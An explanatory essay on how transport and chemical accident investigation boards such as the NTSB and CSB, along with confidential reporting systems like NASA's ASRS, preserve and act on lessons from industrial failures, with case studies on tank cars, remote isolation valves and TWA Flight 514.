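# Accident investigation boards and regulators as external memory of industry failures

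## What are accident investigation boards, and in what sense do they remember?

An accident investigation board is a public body that finds out why accidents happened and recommends changes that might prevent the next one. It cannot order anyone to make those changes, and it does not punish anyone. The best-known example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the more serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, usually called the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), does the same kind of work for chemical plants and refineries.

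Besides explaining particular accidents, boards build up a record of them. Companies often lose the lessons of their own failures as staff leave and sites change hands, and then an accident happens that somebody once knew how to prevent. A published report remains available after the engineers have retired. External memory is knowledge of past failures held outside the firms that had them, in reports, databases, rules or the staff of public bodies. The main question is whether it works better than what firms keep for themselves.

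### Boards, regulators and reporting systems

A board's investigators go to the scene, examine the wreckage and interview the people involved. The CSB can also hold hearings and subpoena witnesses. The board then issues a report on the probable cause, usually with safety recommendations, which are numbered, published requests to a named recipient to make a specific change. By August 2024 the NTSB had issued more than 15,500 of these to more than 2,470 recipients, according to its *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The NTSB tracks the replies, but a recipient can decline. Its 2019 *Testimony Before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation United States Senate* states that the board is not a regulator and does not set operating standards or certify anyone.

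A regulator can make binding rules and enforce them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, pilots and airlines, and it can fine them or take their certificates away. A lesson that reaches the FAA can therefore become an obligation for every operator at once, which no board can manage. The drawback is that an accident may show the regulator's own rules to have been inadequate, and the regulator has an obvious interest in not finding that. (The division of labour is a little untidy in practice. The NTSB also hears appeals from pilots and mariners against the FAA and the Coast Guard, so it has a judicial sideline, though there it judges other agencies' cases.)

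Incident reporting systems gather information at an earlier stage. They collect accounts of errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) from pilots, controllers, nurses and others who were there. Many promise confidentiality or some protection from penalty. A voluntary system depends on what people choose to report and cannot force anyone to make changes. International aviation rules have long provided for such systems. An older edition of the rules on the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv has a chapter on accident prevention that covers incident reporting, databases and the exchange of safety information between states.

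### Why investigators left the regulators

American air accident investigation is four decades older than the NTSB. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the job to the Department of Commerce. According to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, Congress set up a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents in 1938, but two years later the work passed to the new Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules and regulated the airlines' business. The same body therefore wrote the rules and had to judge whether they had failed. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 moved rule-making to the forerunner of today's FAA and left investigation with the Civil Aeronautics Board.

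Congress then created the NTSB as part of a new Department of Transportation, hoping that one organisation covering every mode of transport would do more for safety than separate agencies could. The NTSB opened on 1 April 1967 with 185 staff from the Civil Aeronautics Board's safety bureau (State Aviation Journal, *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*).

The NTSB's place within the Department of Transportation was a problem because the FAA belonged to the same department. The encyclopedia entry *National Transportation Safety Board* notes that the board often ended up investigating the FAA, and EBSCO's *National Transportation Safety Board and Forensics* describes the early board as open to political manipulation. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed the board from the department, effective April 1975. Congress reasoned that no agency could investigate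 properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency. The department's rules and operations affect the safety of the whole transport system, and an accident may expose defects in them, which an investigator inside the department would have to report about its own employer.

The fullest case for separating investigation from regulation concerns the chemical industry. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India and a series of accidents in the United States, Congress provided for the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, modeling it on the NTSB. The committee report in the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History* argues that an agency that both writes rules and investigates accidents will be slow to admit that its requirements were inadequate. It also argues that such agencies tend to look for violations of existing rules, almost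 to the exclusion of causes they cannot prosecute. This is a good point, because when a plant obeys every rule and still explodes, an enforcement officer has no violation to pursue, even though rule-makers have the most to learn from that kind of accident.

The committee also wanted the board to push the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use its new powers over accident prevention, which it doubted the agency would do otherwise. Writing detailed deadlines into the statute seemed too rigid, so the bill required the head of the EPA to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 180 days, with reasons for any refusal. The committee expected the agency to accept most recommendations. It also limited other agencies' control over the board. An earlier draft would have let the EPA and the Department of Labor choose four of the board's five members, but the committee gave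 every appointment to the president, subject to Senate confirmation, and barred other officials from reviewing the board's reports before release.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has five seats. Congress authorised it in 1990, but the CSB dates its funding to 1998, and it began work that January. The eight-year gap suggests how much such boards depend on annual budgets. The White House has since proposed closing the CSB more than once.

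### Why they do not assign blame

Outside the United States, the basic rules come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The annex sets out how states must investigate aircraft accidents, and the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted it in April 1951. Under the current edition, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors may still pursue those responsible, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so in separate proceedings.

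The Senate committee gave practical reasons for the same choice. Investigators need the firm's cooperation, and a firm that expects its answers to turn up in a damages suit will not cooperate fully. The bill therefore kept the CSB's conclusions out of such suits. Boards also work to a looser standard of evidence than courts. They may write that something "may have been an influencing factor", which is useful to an engineer but a poor basis for a verdict. The committee also told the board to investigate every contributing circumstance that somebody could change, whereas a lawsuit requires someone to be liable.

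Annex 13 matters for memory as well as fairness because it requires investigating states to publish their reports. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the state must publish a final report as soon as possible, within twelve months where practicable, and must issue interim statements if the report is late. AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023) notes that the annex also calls for an investigating authority that can withstand political interference.

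States do not always comply. In March 2026 ICAO acknowledged that some had halted investigations or handed them over entirely to other organisations, so that reports came late or never. The concern arose from recent accidents in which unlawful interference was suspected, the kind of case where a government may not want an answer. ICAO's council amended the annex to make clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence without delay. It also added optional guidance on handling conflicts of interest, such as by delegating the investigation to another state. The amendment applies from November 2028.

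### What it means for an organisation to remember

Boards remember in the sense that management research gives to organisational memory, not as a person does. *Organizational Memory* (Walsh and Ungson, 1991) gives the standard definition, which is stored information from an organisation's history that its members can use in present decisions. The requirement that members can use the information is the harder one to meet, and a file that never affects a decision hardly counts as memory.

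*Organizational Memory Studies*, by Foroughi, Coraiola and colleagues, reviews research on how organizations remember. Early work divided learning into acquiring, storing and retrieving knowledge, and held that organizations store knowledge in "retention bins" such as employees, routines, structures and culture. Later scholars found this too mechanical. They argued that people in a group keep reinterpreting the past and arguing over it, and that what they remember depends on what matters to them now. For example, a manager may read about another company's explosion and conclude that it could not happen at their own. The literature also treats some forgetting as useful, since obsolete knowledge can crowd out better ideas.

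Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), argued in a 1993 book that organisations have no memory. Individuals learn, he wrote in its opening, "but they leave the organisation, taking their knowledge with them" (quoted by Mellin and Bond in *Learning Lessons from Accidents*). Kletz thought that accidents recur mostly because people do not use knowledge that is already available.

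That complaint adds a step beyond storage and retrieval. In *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*, Wood, Koutelos and colleagues (2022) describe a chain that runs from investigation through reporting and dissemination to implementation, and they call the earlier steps impotent without the last. Combining the two literatures gives four steps. Somebody has to capture the lesson, store it, find it again when it becomes relevant, and act on it. If any of these steps fails, the lesson is lost.

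### Where firms lose the lesson

Capture fails when an inquiry stops too early. In an example from Wood and colleagues, a firm fixes a broken pipe, but nobody asks whether a decision to cut maintenance costs caused the break. Sometimes there is no proper inquiry. *Organisational Amnesia* (Berman and Wright, 2015) mentions an Airbus A320 that lost an engine cowling after take-off in 2013 because a latch was badly fastened. A320s had lost cowlings this way before, but nobody had classed the problem as a flight safety issue.

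Companies can lose what they have learned from accidents when staff leave or businesses are bought and sold, as Kletz's safety newsletter illustrates. He started it in 1968 as a monthly newsletter for about 30 colleagues at ICI. By the mid-1970s about 2,500 copies went out, many to other companies, which sent him reports of their own accidents in exchange and trusted him not to reveal where they had happened. Kletz (2008) recounts in *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?* that he retired in 1982 and that the newsletter stopped 18 months later, when his successor retired early. ICI has since closed or sold every plant it owned in 1982 except the paint factories. An outside body, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, put all 171 issues online.

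Ordinary forgetting is even faster. AIChE's *How to Communicate Accidents* reports that Barry Throness compared his company's safety database with what its employees could recall, and found that memories of major incidents were almost completely gone after three years. That is only one company, and others have done better. A contributor to The Chemical Engineer's *From Black Books to Learning* describes a site whose "Black Book" held reports of its worst accidents back to the 1930s, though somebody had to spend time keeping it complete.

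Finding a lesson again is hard because the person who needs it may not know it exists. Mellin and Bond imagine an engineer designing a distillation column for ethylene oxide. An accident database would show that nine such columns had exploded, but they concede that nobody can count on the engineer to look. They proposed design software that underlines dangerous combinations in red, as a word processor underlines misspellings. The same problem arises when people remove safeguards. In *Corporate memory matters*, Morse points out that people on Britain's railways will weaken a defence if they do not know why it is there.

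People may know a lesson well and still fail to apply it. In one of his newsletters, Kletz describes a company that responded to the 1966 fire at Feyzin in France, which killed 18 people, by writing and publicising standards for handling liquefied petroleum gas, inspecting its equipment and spending £30,000 on improvements at a single plant. Somebody then fitted that plant with a brass valve of the sort used in domestic heating, and the installer, the supervisor and the people who used it all failed to notice anything wrong. Human Factors 101's *Remembering Trevor Kletz* (2020), by a former safety regulator, argues more generally that companies mistake sharing a lesson for learning it. Commercial pressure makes this worse. Berman and Wright describe how the wish to avoid an unplanned shutdown leads people to treat a deviation as normal.

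### What an outsider might do better, or worse

The best argument for outside memory is that a company's oversight tends to decay along with its standards. Berman and Wright find that the same things tend to erode both, such as complacency after years of good results, so nobody inside notices. Early research on the problem pointed to outside defences, including a regulator with the power to insist. Berman and Wright do not regard the need for these defences as settled, because newer schools of safety thinking offer some hope that organisations can become more self-reliant.

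An outsider can also compare many firms and publish what a firm would keep quiet, so that its competitors can learn from it too. Wood and colleagues list fear of legal consequences among the reasons companies do not circulate their findings.

A board sees only a small share of what goes wrong. The CSB has sent investigators to roughly 180 incidents since 1998, while a plant's own staff see every leak. Outsiders also know less about how a particular plant runs from day to day, and a board must leave it to others to act on what it learns. Boards' archives can be hard to use as well. Wood and colleagues complain that public accident databases sort information in different ways, are often available in only one language, and mostly record direct causes, such as a failed seal, but not whether poor maintenance led to them. They also list recent accidents at four chemical sites, in Spain, France,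 Germany and the United States, for which relevant lessons were already public. Information about what contamination does to ammonium nitrate was publicly available before the 2013 explosion at West Fertilizer in Texas.

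## How does a board turn an accident into a lasting record, and how often is it acted on?

An NTSB investigation starts with a decision about whether to send anyone to the scene. The board takes on more than 1,300 new accidents in the United States each year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), and it had 416 employees in September 2025. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 242 launches, the board's word for sending a team. Most of the other cases are light-aircraft accidents, which investigators handle largely from their desks. An appendix of about twenty pages lists railway and pipeline accidents for which the board did not complete a legally required investigation.

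### From the wreck to the report

The derailment near Bordulac, North Dakota, in July 2024 is a good example of the full process. A Canadian Pacific Kansas City Railroad (CPKC) freight train derailed at about 3:36 a.m., and 17 of the 29 derailed cars were tank cars carrying hazardous materials. The NTSB's *Canadian Pacific Kansas City Railroad Derailment with Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release* (2026) describes how methanol spilled and caught fire. The fire heated nearby tanks of anhydrous ammonia, which is poisonous to breathe, until three of them tore open. No one was injured.

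Investigators began arriving the next day. An investigator-in-charge led specialists in hazardous materials, train operations, signals, event recorders, weather and metallurgy. Such a team's factual reports, interview transcripts and photographs go into a public docket, an online file that anyone can read, normally before the board votes on its conclusions. Someone who doubts those conclusions decades later can go back to the evidence.

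Staff then write an analysis with numbered findings, and the board's members vote on it. The Bordulac investigation produced 16 findings. The first rules out the weather, the crew and the condition of the train, among other things, so later readers need not suspect them. Others trace the derailment to a concrete drainage culvert under the track. Its segments had separated, and erosion had hollowed out the ground until the track collapsed beneath the train. The board found that CPKC inspected its culverts often enough, but that its inspectors looked in from the ends, where they could not see much, and had little guidance on how to rate what they did see. The railway's own photographs from May 2023 show a low section of track bed at the same milepost, which looks in hindsight like a warning sign, but nobody acted on it.

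The board gives the probable cause in a short formal statement, in this case that the ground supporting the track collapsed, and then lists contributing factors. It also lists factors that made the accident worse without causing it, such as weak tank cars and the placing of methanol close to ammonia. Including these factors widens the lesson, because better tank cars help in any derailment, while better culvert inspection prevents only one kind.

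Recommendations come last. After Bordulac, the board issued 11 new ones to CPKC, two railway associations and the federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). The law requires it to set out the evidence behind each. The whole process took 22 months, but many recipients act sooner. The NTSB counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, typically changes that firms and agencies made during an investigation. For example, after a light rail car hit the end of the track at Norristown, Pennsylvania, in May 2025, the operator cut the approach speed at its terminal stations from 15 mph to 5 mph.

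### Experts from the companies under investigation

The board cannot employ a specialist in every valve, aircraft and signalling system, so it uses outside experts. Under the party system, organisations with a product, employee or operation involved in an accident send technical experts, who work in groups under an NTSB investigator. The Bordulac investigation had ten parties: CPKC, two federal regulators, three tank car companies, a valve manufacturer and three unions. Parties may propose findings to the board but take no part in its analysis or vote. They may not send lawyers or insurers, and must leave public statements to the board. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that CPKC officials could not answer questions about the derailment during the investigation.

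The arrangement brings in engineers who know the equipment, and the company hears of a defect almost as soon as the investigators do. But the company also expects lawsuits, and because the rules keep claimants out, only one side of the coming litigation has people inside the investigation. In a 2000 study commissioned by the NTSB, RAND concluded that these conflicts of interest could threaten the integrity of investigations and urged the board to draw more on independent experts.

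The board can discipline a party that breaks the rules, but only mildly. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed unpublished details of an inquiry with reporters. The inquiry concerned a door plug that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January. Boeing remained a party, presumably because the board still needed its records and engineers. The outcome was nonetheless unfavorable to Boeing, as the board determined that four critical bolts were missing when the aircraft reached the airline. The best safeguard is probably evidence that the board can examine itself. In 2025 its laboratories completed 210 reports on materials and read out 529 recorders and other devices.

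### How the board follows up

Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each recommendation in writing, half the time Congress gave the EPA to answer the CSB. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and give a timetable or reasons. Companies and trade associations don't have to answer, and the board can only keep writing to them.

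NTSB staff assess each reply and propose a status, which the board members approve. The main ones work as follows:

- **Open—Acceptable Response:** the recipient has a plan that would satisfy the board once complete.
- **Open—Unacceptable Response:** the recipient has refused or is doing too little, but the board has not given up.
- **Closed—Acceptable Action:** the recipient has done what the board wanted. A variant covers recipients who reached the same end by another route.
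- **Closed—Unacceptable Action:** the recipient has not done it, and the board sees no point in arguing further.

The board also closes some recommendations because events have made them irrelevant or a newer recommendation has replaced them. When it closes one to the Department of Transportation or the Coast Guard as unacceptable, it must explain its reasoning to Congress in its annual report.

Anyone can search the NTSB's investigations and recommendations in a database called CAROL (Case Analysis and Reporting Online). The agency planned to release AI tools in fiscal year 2026 for exploring its library, which might help engineers find relevant accidents they don't know about.

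If the same problem leads to another accident, the NTSB can reiterate its old recommendation in the new report, with new evidence and some new publicity. From 1990 it also kept a Most Wanted List, a short selection of safety improvements to promote to legislators and the press. The last edition appears to have been for 2021 to 2023, with ten items. The board now describes its outreach in terms of "safety priorities and critical safety recommendations".

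### How often recipients act

By 30 September 2025, the NTSB had issued 15,682 recommendations, of which 1,143, or about 7 percent, were still open. Highway safety accounted for 454 of the open ones, aviation for 300 and railways for 250. The board has often said that recipients adopt around 80 percent of its recommendations over the long run. The success rate was higher among those closed in calendar year 2025, at about 90 percent, with 113 closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable.

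That rate makes recipients look more responsive than they are, because it leaves out open recommendations, and one that an agency resists can stay open for years. The NTSB's published figures for the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard show how much this matters.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable, 2025 | Closed as unacceptable, 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response, end of 2025 |
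|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| PHMSA | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Other transportation offices | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets safety standards for cars, earned an acceptable closure in all five of its closed cases, but it also has 62 open recommendations on which the board considers its response unacceptable. The FAA earned an acceptable closure in 9 of 15 cases. Recipients outside these agencies, such as companies, states and trade associations, earned one in 77 of 82. One year's numbers are small, and regulators tend to get the harder requests. A new rule has to go through public comment and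 cost-benefit analysis, while a company may only need to rewrite a manual. Even so, 197 unacceptable responses is a lot compared with 36 acceptable closures in a year.

In the fiscal year to September 2025, the NTSB issued more recommendations (138) than it closed as acceptable (79). For recommendations to private industry alone, the figures were 39 and 10. Acceptable closures that year were well below the 2021 to 2025 average of 188 a year. Urgency also affects how quickly recommendations are acted on. After the January 2025 midair collision over Washington, the Secretary of Transportation acted at once on recommendations that the board issued in March, whereas those on train control, fuel tanks and cockpit cameras waited for decades.

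The CSB works on a smaller scale. In late 2026 it reported a total of 1,061 recommendations, of which 129 (12 percent) were still open. The open share has halved since January 2017, when its *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* page listed 189 of 788 as open.

The other 932 include recommendations that were not adopted, because the CSB also closes a recommendation when the recipient refuses it, the plant has burned down, or the company has gone out of business. The CSB's *Recommendations* page lists five made to the power company Xcel Energy after a 2007 fire killed five workers inside a water tunnel in Colorado. Xcel satisfied the board on four. The board closed the fifth, on revising the company's rules for entering confined spaces, after judging Xcel's response unacceptable.

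### What an acceptable closure proves

An acceptable closure means that the recipient satisfied the board, but the hazard may remain. The best evidence on this comes from the CSB's work on remote isolation, meaning equipment such as valves that operators can shut from a safe distance, so that nobody has to walk into a vapour cloud to stop a leak. CSB's *Remote Isolation of Process Equipment* (2024) describes a 1975 fire at the Gulf Oil refinery in Philadelphia that killed eight firefighters. During the fire, firefighters pushed a rowboat through hot crude oil, foam and water to close a valve by hand.

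After a 2005 explosion at a Formosa Plastics plant in Texas, the CSB asked an industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, to write guidance on remote isolation. The centre did so, and in 2008 the CSB judged the response acceptable and closed the recommendation. After a 2007 fire at a Valero refinery, also in Texas, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) to make remote isolation valves a condition of complying with its fire protection guidance. API instead wrote that companies "should" consider the valves where a review establishes a need. The CSB accepted this as an alternative and closed the recommendation in 2016.

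In 2019 alone, a lack of remote isolation worsened four more accidents that the CSB investigated. One led to the closure of the same Philadelphia refinery as in the 1975 rowboat episode. Another killed a worker at KMCO, a chemical company in Crosby, Texas. An insurance report had advised KMCO to install remote valves in 2010, but the company's 2014 and 2015 hazard analyses did not cover them.

Both earlier closures were defensible, because the CSB had asked organizations that publish guidance to issue some, and they did. But plants remained free to ignore it. In 2024 the CSB concluded that voluntary guidance was not enough. It asked API for mandatory wording and asked the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to amend their regulations.

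API responded in May 2026 with a new edition of its practice on refinery valves, which changes "should" to "shall" in several clauses and adds requirements for storage tanks. Messer (2026), the CSB's general counsel, recorded in *Board Action Report* that the board closed the recommendation as acceptable that July. But API cannot fine a plant that disregards its standards, so much still depends on the two regulators, the EPA and OSHA. In July 2024 the CSB listed its recommendations to both as awaiting a response. In November 2026 it was still arguing for change, with a new safety video on the subject.

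Closure is also limited as a form of memory because follow-up normally stops afterward. If a company adopts a procedure and drops it ten years later, the database will still show an acceptable action.

### The DOT-111 tank car

The DOT-111 is a railway tank car that punctures easily in derailments. The NTSB has investigated its failures since the 1990s, according to the board's *North Dakota Derailment and Hazardous Materials Release Prompts Renewed Call* (2026). In June 2009, 19 of these cars carrying ethanol derailed at Cherry Valley, Illinois. The accident killed one person and injured seven others who had stopped their cars at a level crossing. The board asked PHMSA to require tanks that resist puncture, better protection for the fittings on top, and outlet valves that stay shut in a crash.

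The railway industry introduced a somewhat stronger version of the DOT-111 tank car, the CPC-1232, in 2011. Two years later a runaway oil train derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fire killed 47 people. Canadian investigators found that 59 of the 63 derailed DOT-111s were damaged on the upper part of at least one end. In 2015 PHMSA and the Federal Railroad Administration adopted a new standard, the DOT-117, with shields covering the full height of each end. DOT-111s stopped carrying ethanol in 2023, while CPC-1232s may carry some other flammable liquids until 1 May 2029. Owners could also convert old cars into DOT-117Rs.

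In 2020 the board recommended a stopgap, R-20-27, which asked three industry associations for guidelines on placing the weakest cars where they were least likely to derail or be damaged. Two of them produced best practices, and in June 2022 the board closed their part as acceptable. The Association of American Railroads declined, arguing that the ethanol cars would soon be gone and that the guidance was not worth the time and money. The NTSB lists the association's response as unacceptable but the recommendation as a whole as Open—Acceptable Response, so the overall status doesn't show the refusal.

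DOT-111 tank cars failed again in February 2023, when a Norfolk Southern train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. The board found that the industry could replace the cars faster but had business reasons not to. In 2024, the board asked PHMSA to obtain the legal authority to bring forward the deadline for replacing the cars (R-24-12), and to extend the newer standard to non-pressure cars carrying any hazardous material (R-24-13). PHMSA agreed with both that October but said that mandating the newer cars would require legislation. Federal Railroad Administration officials had told Insurance Journal that the deadline might move by a year, but probably not much more.

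By then the Bordulac derailment had happened. One of the punctured methanol cars was a CPC-1232 with shields covering only half the height of each end. One shield had come off, and at the other end the puncture was above the shield. Converted DOT-117Rs also ruptured. According to research cited by the NTSB, they are about three times as likely to release their contents in an accident as cars built to the newer standard, so converting older cars had turned out to be a weak part of the 2015 remedy.

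The board reiterated both recommendations in its May 2026 report and publicised them on 11 June. It changed their status from Open—Initial Response Received to Open—Acceptable Response, pending legislation, because PHMSA had agreed with them, started a study of the costs and safety effects, and given Congress technical help. The 2029 deadline had not changed. In 2024 about 25,000 of the older cars, including 11,625 CPC-1232s, were still carrying flammable liquids.

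## What do confidential incident reporting systems keep that accident reports miss?

Investigators write an accident report only after something has crashed, burned or sunk. Often someone had already made the same mistake without causing an accident, and that person can explain what went wrong in ways that investigators can't learn from wreckage. Confidential reporting systems collect these accounts. The best-known one, in American aviation, grew out of a crash much like one that another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a few weeks earlier.

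### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport diverted to Dulles because of the weather. When it was 44 miles away, a controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without giving an altitude restriction. The captain took this to mean he could descend to 1,800 feet at once. On the way down he noticed the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one route into the approach, but decided the figure did not apply to him. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

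The NTSB's report on the crash of TWA Flight 514 describes another crew that had misread the same approach in the same way about six weeks earlier. That crew also descended to 1,800 feet too soon but landed safely, realised their mistake afterwards, and told their company through an anonymous reporting programme it had started that January. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* names the company as United Airlines. United spoke to the control tower at Dulles and sent its own crews a notice that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. It saw no need to make recommendations to the FAA and had no regular way of warning other airlines. The FAA now accepts that wider circulation might have prevented the TWA crash.

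The FAA had heard about the problem years before the crash, so the usual account is a little kind to it. The US Air Force questioned the agency's approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA about clearances that gave no altitude and called the situation potentially disastrous. That December the FAA issued a notice cautioning its controllers about the misunderstanding. It meant to work the notice into their handbooks, but cancelled it the following June. The agency lost the lesson, and after the crash its witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the phrase. A report of United's near miss would have given the FAA a recent case in which the misunderstanding almost killed people.

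### A system the regulator does not run

The FAA opened a reporting programme in spring 1975. It received no reports in its first six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners. Linda Connell, a former director of the system that replaced it, told AOPA that the airline pilots' union had warned the FAA that it could not collect the reports itself, presumably because it could also suspend a pilot's licence. NASA had researchers who studied human error in aviation, and it had no power to punish anyone. It opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA funding on 15 April 1976.

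Anyone can file a report, including controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators. The reporter's name goes on a strip at the top of the form. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Analysts combine reports of the same event, choose some for detailed coding and remove anything that could identify the people involved, often replacing airport names with "ZZZ". Staff then destroy the originals.

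The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the protections for people who report incidents. The FAA will not use a report as evidence against anyone in it. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if they broke the rule inadvertently and filed a report within ten days. People lose this protection from penalties if the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years, or if the event involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. NASA, which receives the reports, passes those about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

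According to AOPA, about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, which suggests that many reporters aren't filing to protect themselves. The FAA states that NASA has never breached its promise of confidentiality.

### What happens to the reports

By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, so it gets more reports in an ordinary week than the NTSB gets new accidents in a year.

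When a report describes a hazard that somebody could remove, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible. It had sent more than 8,150 by its fiftieth anniversary. In 2023, an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles led the airport to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alerted the FAA to a navigation point where pilots' and controllers' charts showed aircraft circling in different directions. A crash investigation board would have had no reason to look at either hazard until something went wrong.

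NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In its first three months, ASRS received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts, according to Charles Billings, a member of the original NASA team. Recipients answered 108 of the alerts and were acting on 70, just over half of the total. This is a fair result for a new office with no powers, though it doesn't show how many of the hazards were eliminated.

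NASA sent about one alert for every 11 reports in those first months, but only about one for every 250 in February 2026 (36 alerts for 8,846 reports). Some of this drop is probably harmless, since many reports describe a slip that the crew corrected, and several can concern the same hazard. But intake has grown from about 400 reports a month to more than 8,800, and experts still need time to read them. In Connell's day, ASRS had 28 full- and part-time staff, and only about 7 percent of reports reached the public database.

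Use of the archive is also uneven. ASRS staff will search the database on request, but between 2014 and 2023 the FAA asked only 58 times and the airlines 43 times. Visitors to the public version run more than 2,000 searches a month, which partly makes up for the low number of requests.

### When airlines pool their data

ASRS depends on people noticing problems and reporting them. Airlines have since added two other sources of information. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which American Airlines pioneered in 1994, employees report their own errors to the airline and the FAA with protection from punishment. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) is the routine analysis of data from aircraft recorders, which airlines once examined mainly after accidents. It can reveal a bad approach that the crew forgot or never noticed.

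In 2007 the FAA began combining the two in a shared system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data, and the airlines remove the names of crews and companies before sending it. A board of government, airline, manufacturer and union representatives decides how analysts may use it. Pooling helps because a problem that looks like bad luck at one airline may affect all of them. For example, analysts studied unnecessary ground-proximity warnings in Northern California, and the FAA used the findings to locate other places in the country with the same problem.

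The Department of Transportation's inspector general audited ASIAS in *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). By then the system could draw on more than 136,000 crew reports and data from 9 million flights. The FAA said the system captured confidential data from 95 percent of airline operations, but recorder data covered only about 41 percent. One airline was capturing only 60 to 75 percent of its recorder data because it lacked the maintenance staff to download the rest.

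The auditors' larger complaint was that FAA inspectors, who check that airlines operate safely, could not use the confidential data. Of the surveyed inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS, 74 percent thought that national trends would improve their oversight, because a problem at one airline might prompt them to look for it at the airlines they oversaw. The FAA had promised its Flight Standards staff, who set safety standards and oversee airlines, access to trends in 2010 so that they could write guidance for inspectors, but then delayed this until December 2015. DOT OIG (2021) found that inspectors still had no access to national trends, although ASIAS by then covered 99 percent of airline operations. The FAA had also delayed its plan to predict risks before accidents happened, from 2018 to 2025.

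The FAA's defence is that airlines never supplied this information for surveillance. They supply it voluntarily and could stop, which is a good reason to keep individual crew reports away from inspectors but a much weaker reason to withhold national trends, which need not identify any airline. Having a large store of data also hasn't ensured that anyone searches it for signs of the next accident. The NTSB listed a lack of proactive data sharing and safety analysis among the failings behind the 2025 midair collision near Washington.

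### Why the reports cannot give a rate

Nobody knows how many similar events go unreported, so a count of reports does not measure danger. ASRS intake fell by 39 percent, from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

Smaller changes are harder to interpret. AIN (2025) covered a fall in crew reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a programme for charter and business operators. The foundation suggested that safety might have improved or that reports might be seasonal, but cautioned that employees might simply have reported less. ACSF (2026) concluded that its data could show where risk was concentrated but not how much the risk had changed. Today's databases of AI incidents can't show how much risk has changed either.

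Reporters also have different incentives. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has reason to file within ten days to protect their certificate, while a passer-by who spots a loose panel does not. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports and mechanics filed 260. The lower count for mechanics does not show that maintenance causes few problems.

Confidentiality also makes the reports difficult to check. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify or validate them. An NTSB docket preserves the original interviews and photographs, but the original of an ASRS report no longer exists and nobody can trace its author. That protection persuaded the author to write the report, so NASA could not make reports easier to check without discouraging people from submitting them. The reports are good evidence that a certain kind of mistake can happen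 and of how it felt in the cockpit, but weak evidence about any particular flight.

Protection from punishment can also be abused. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* covers an audit in which the inspector general called the airline-run programmes a "missed opportunity" and told the FAA to make clear to employees that the programmes were not an amnesty. The auditors asked for a central database of the reports and an analysis of trends.

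### Has reporting reduced accidents?

ASRS has probably prevented accidents, but NASA describes the number as "unknowable". Because the system was open to the whole country from the start, there is no comparable group of American airlines without it. It also began just after the FAA's deadline of December 1975 for airlines to fit ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain. The FAA credits these devices and their successors with helping to cut such crashes from one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. Near-miss reports may have helped too, but no one can separate the two effects using accident totals.

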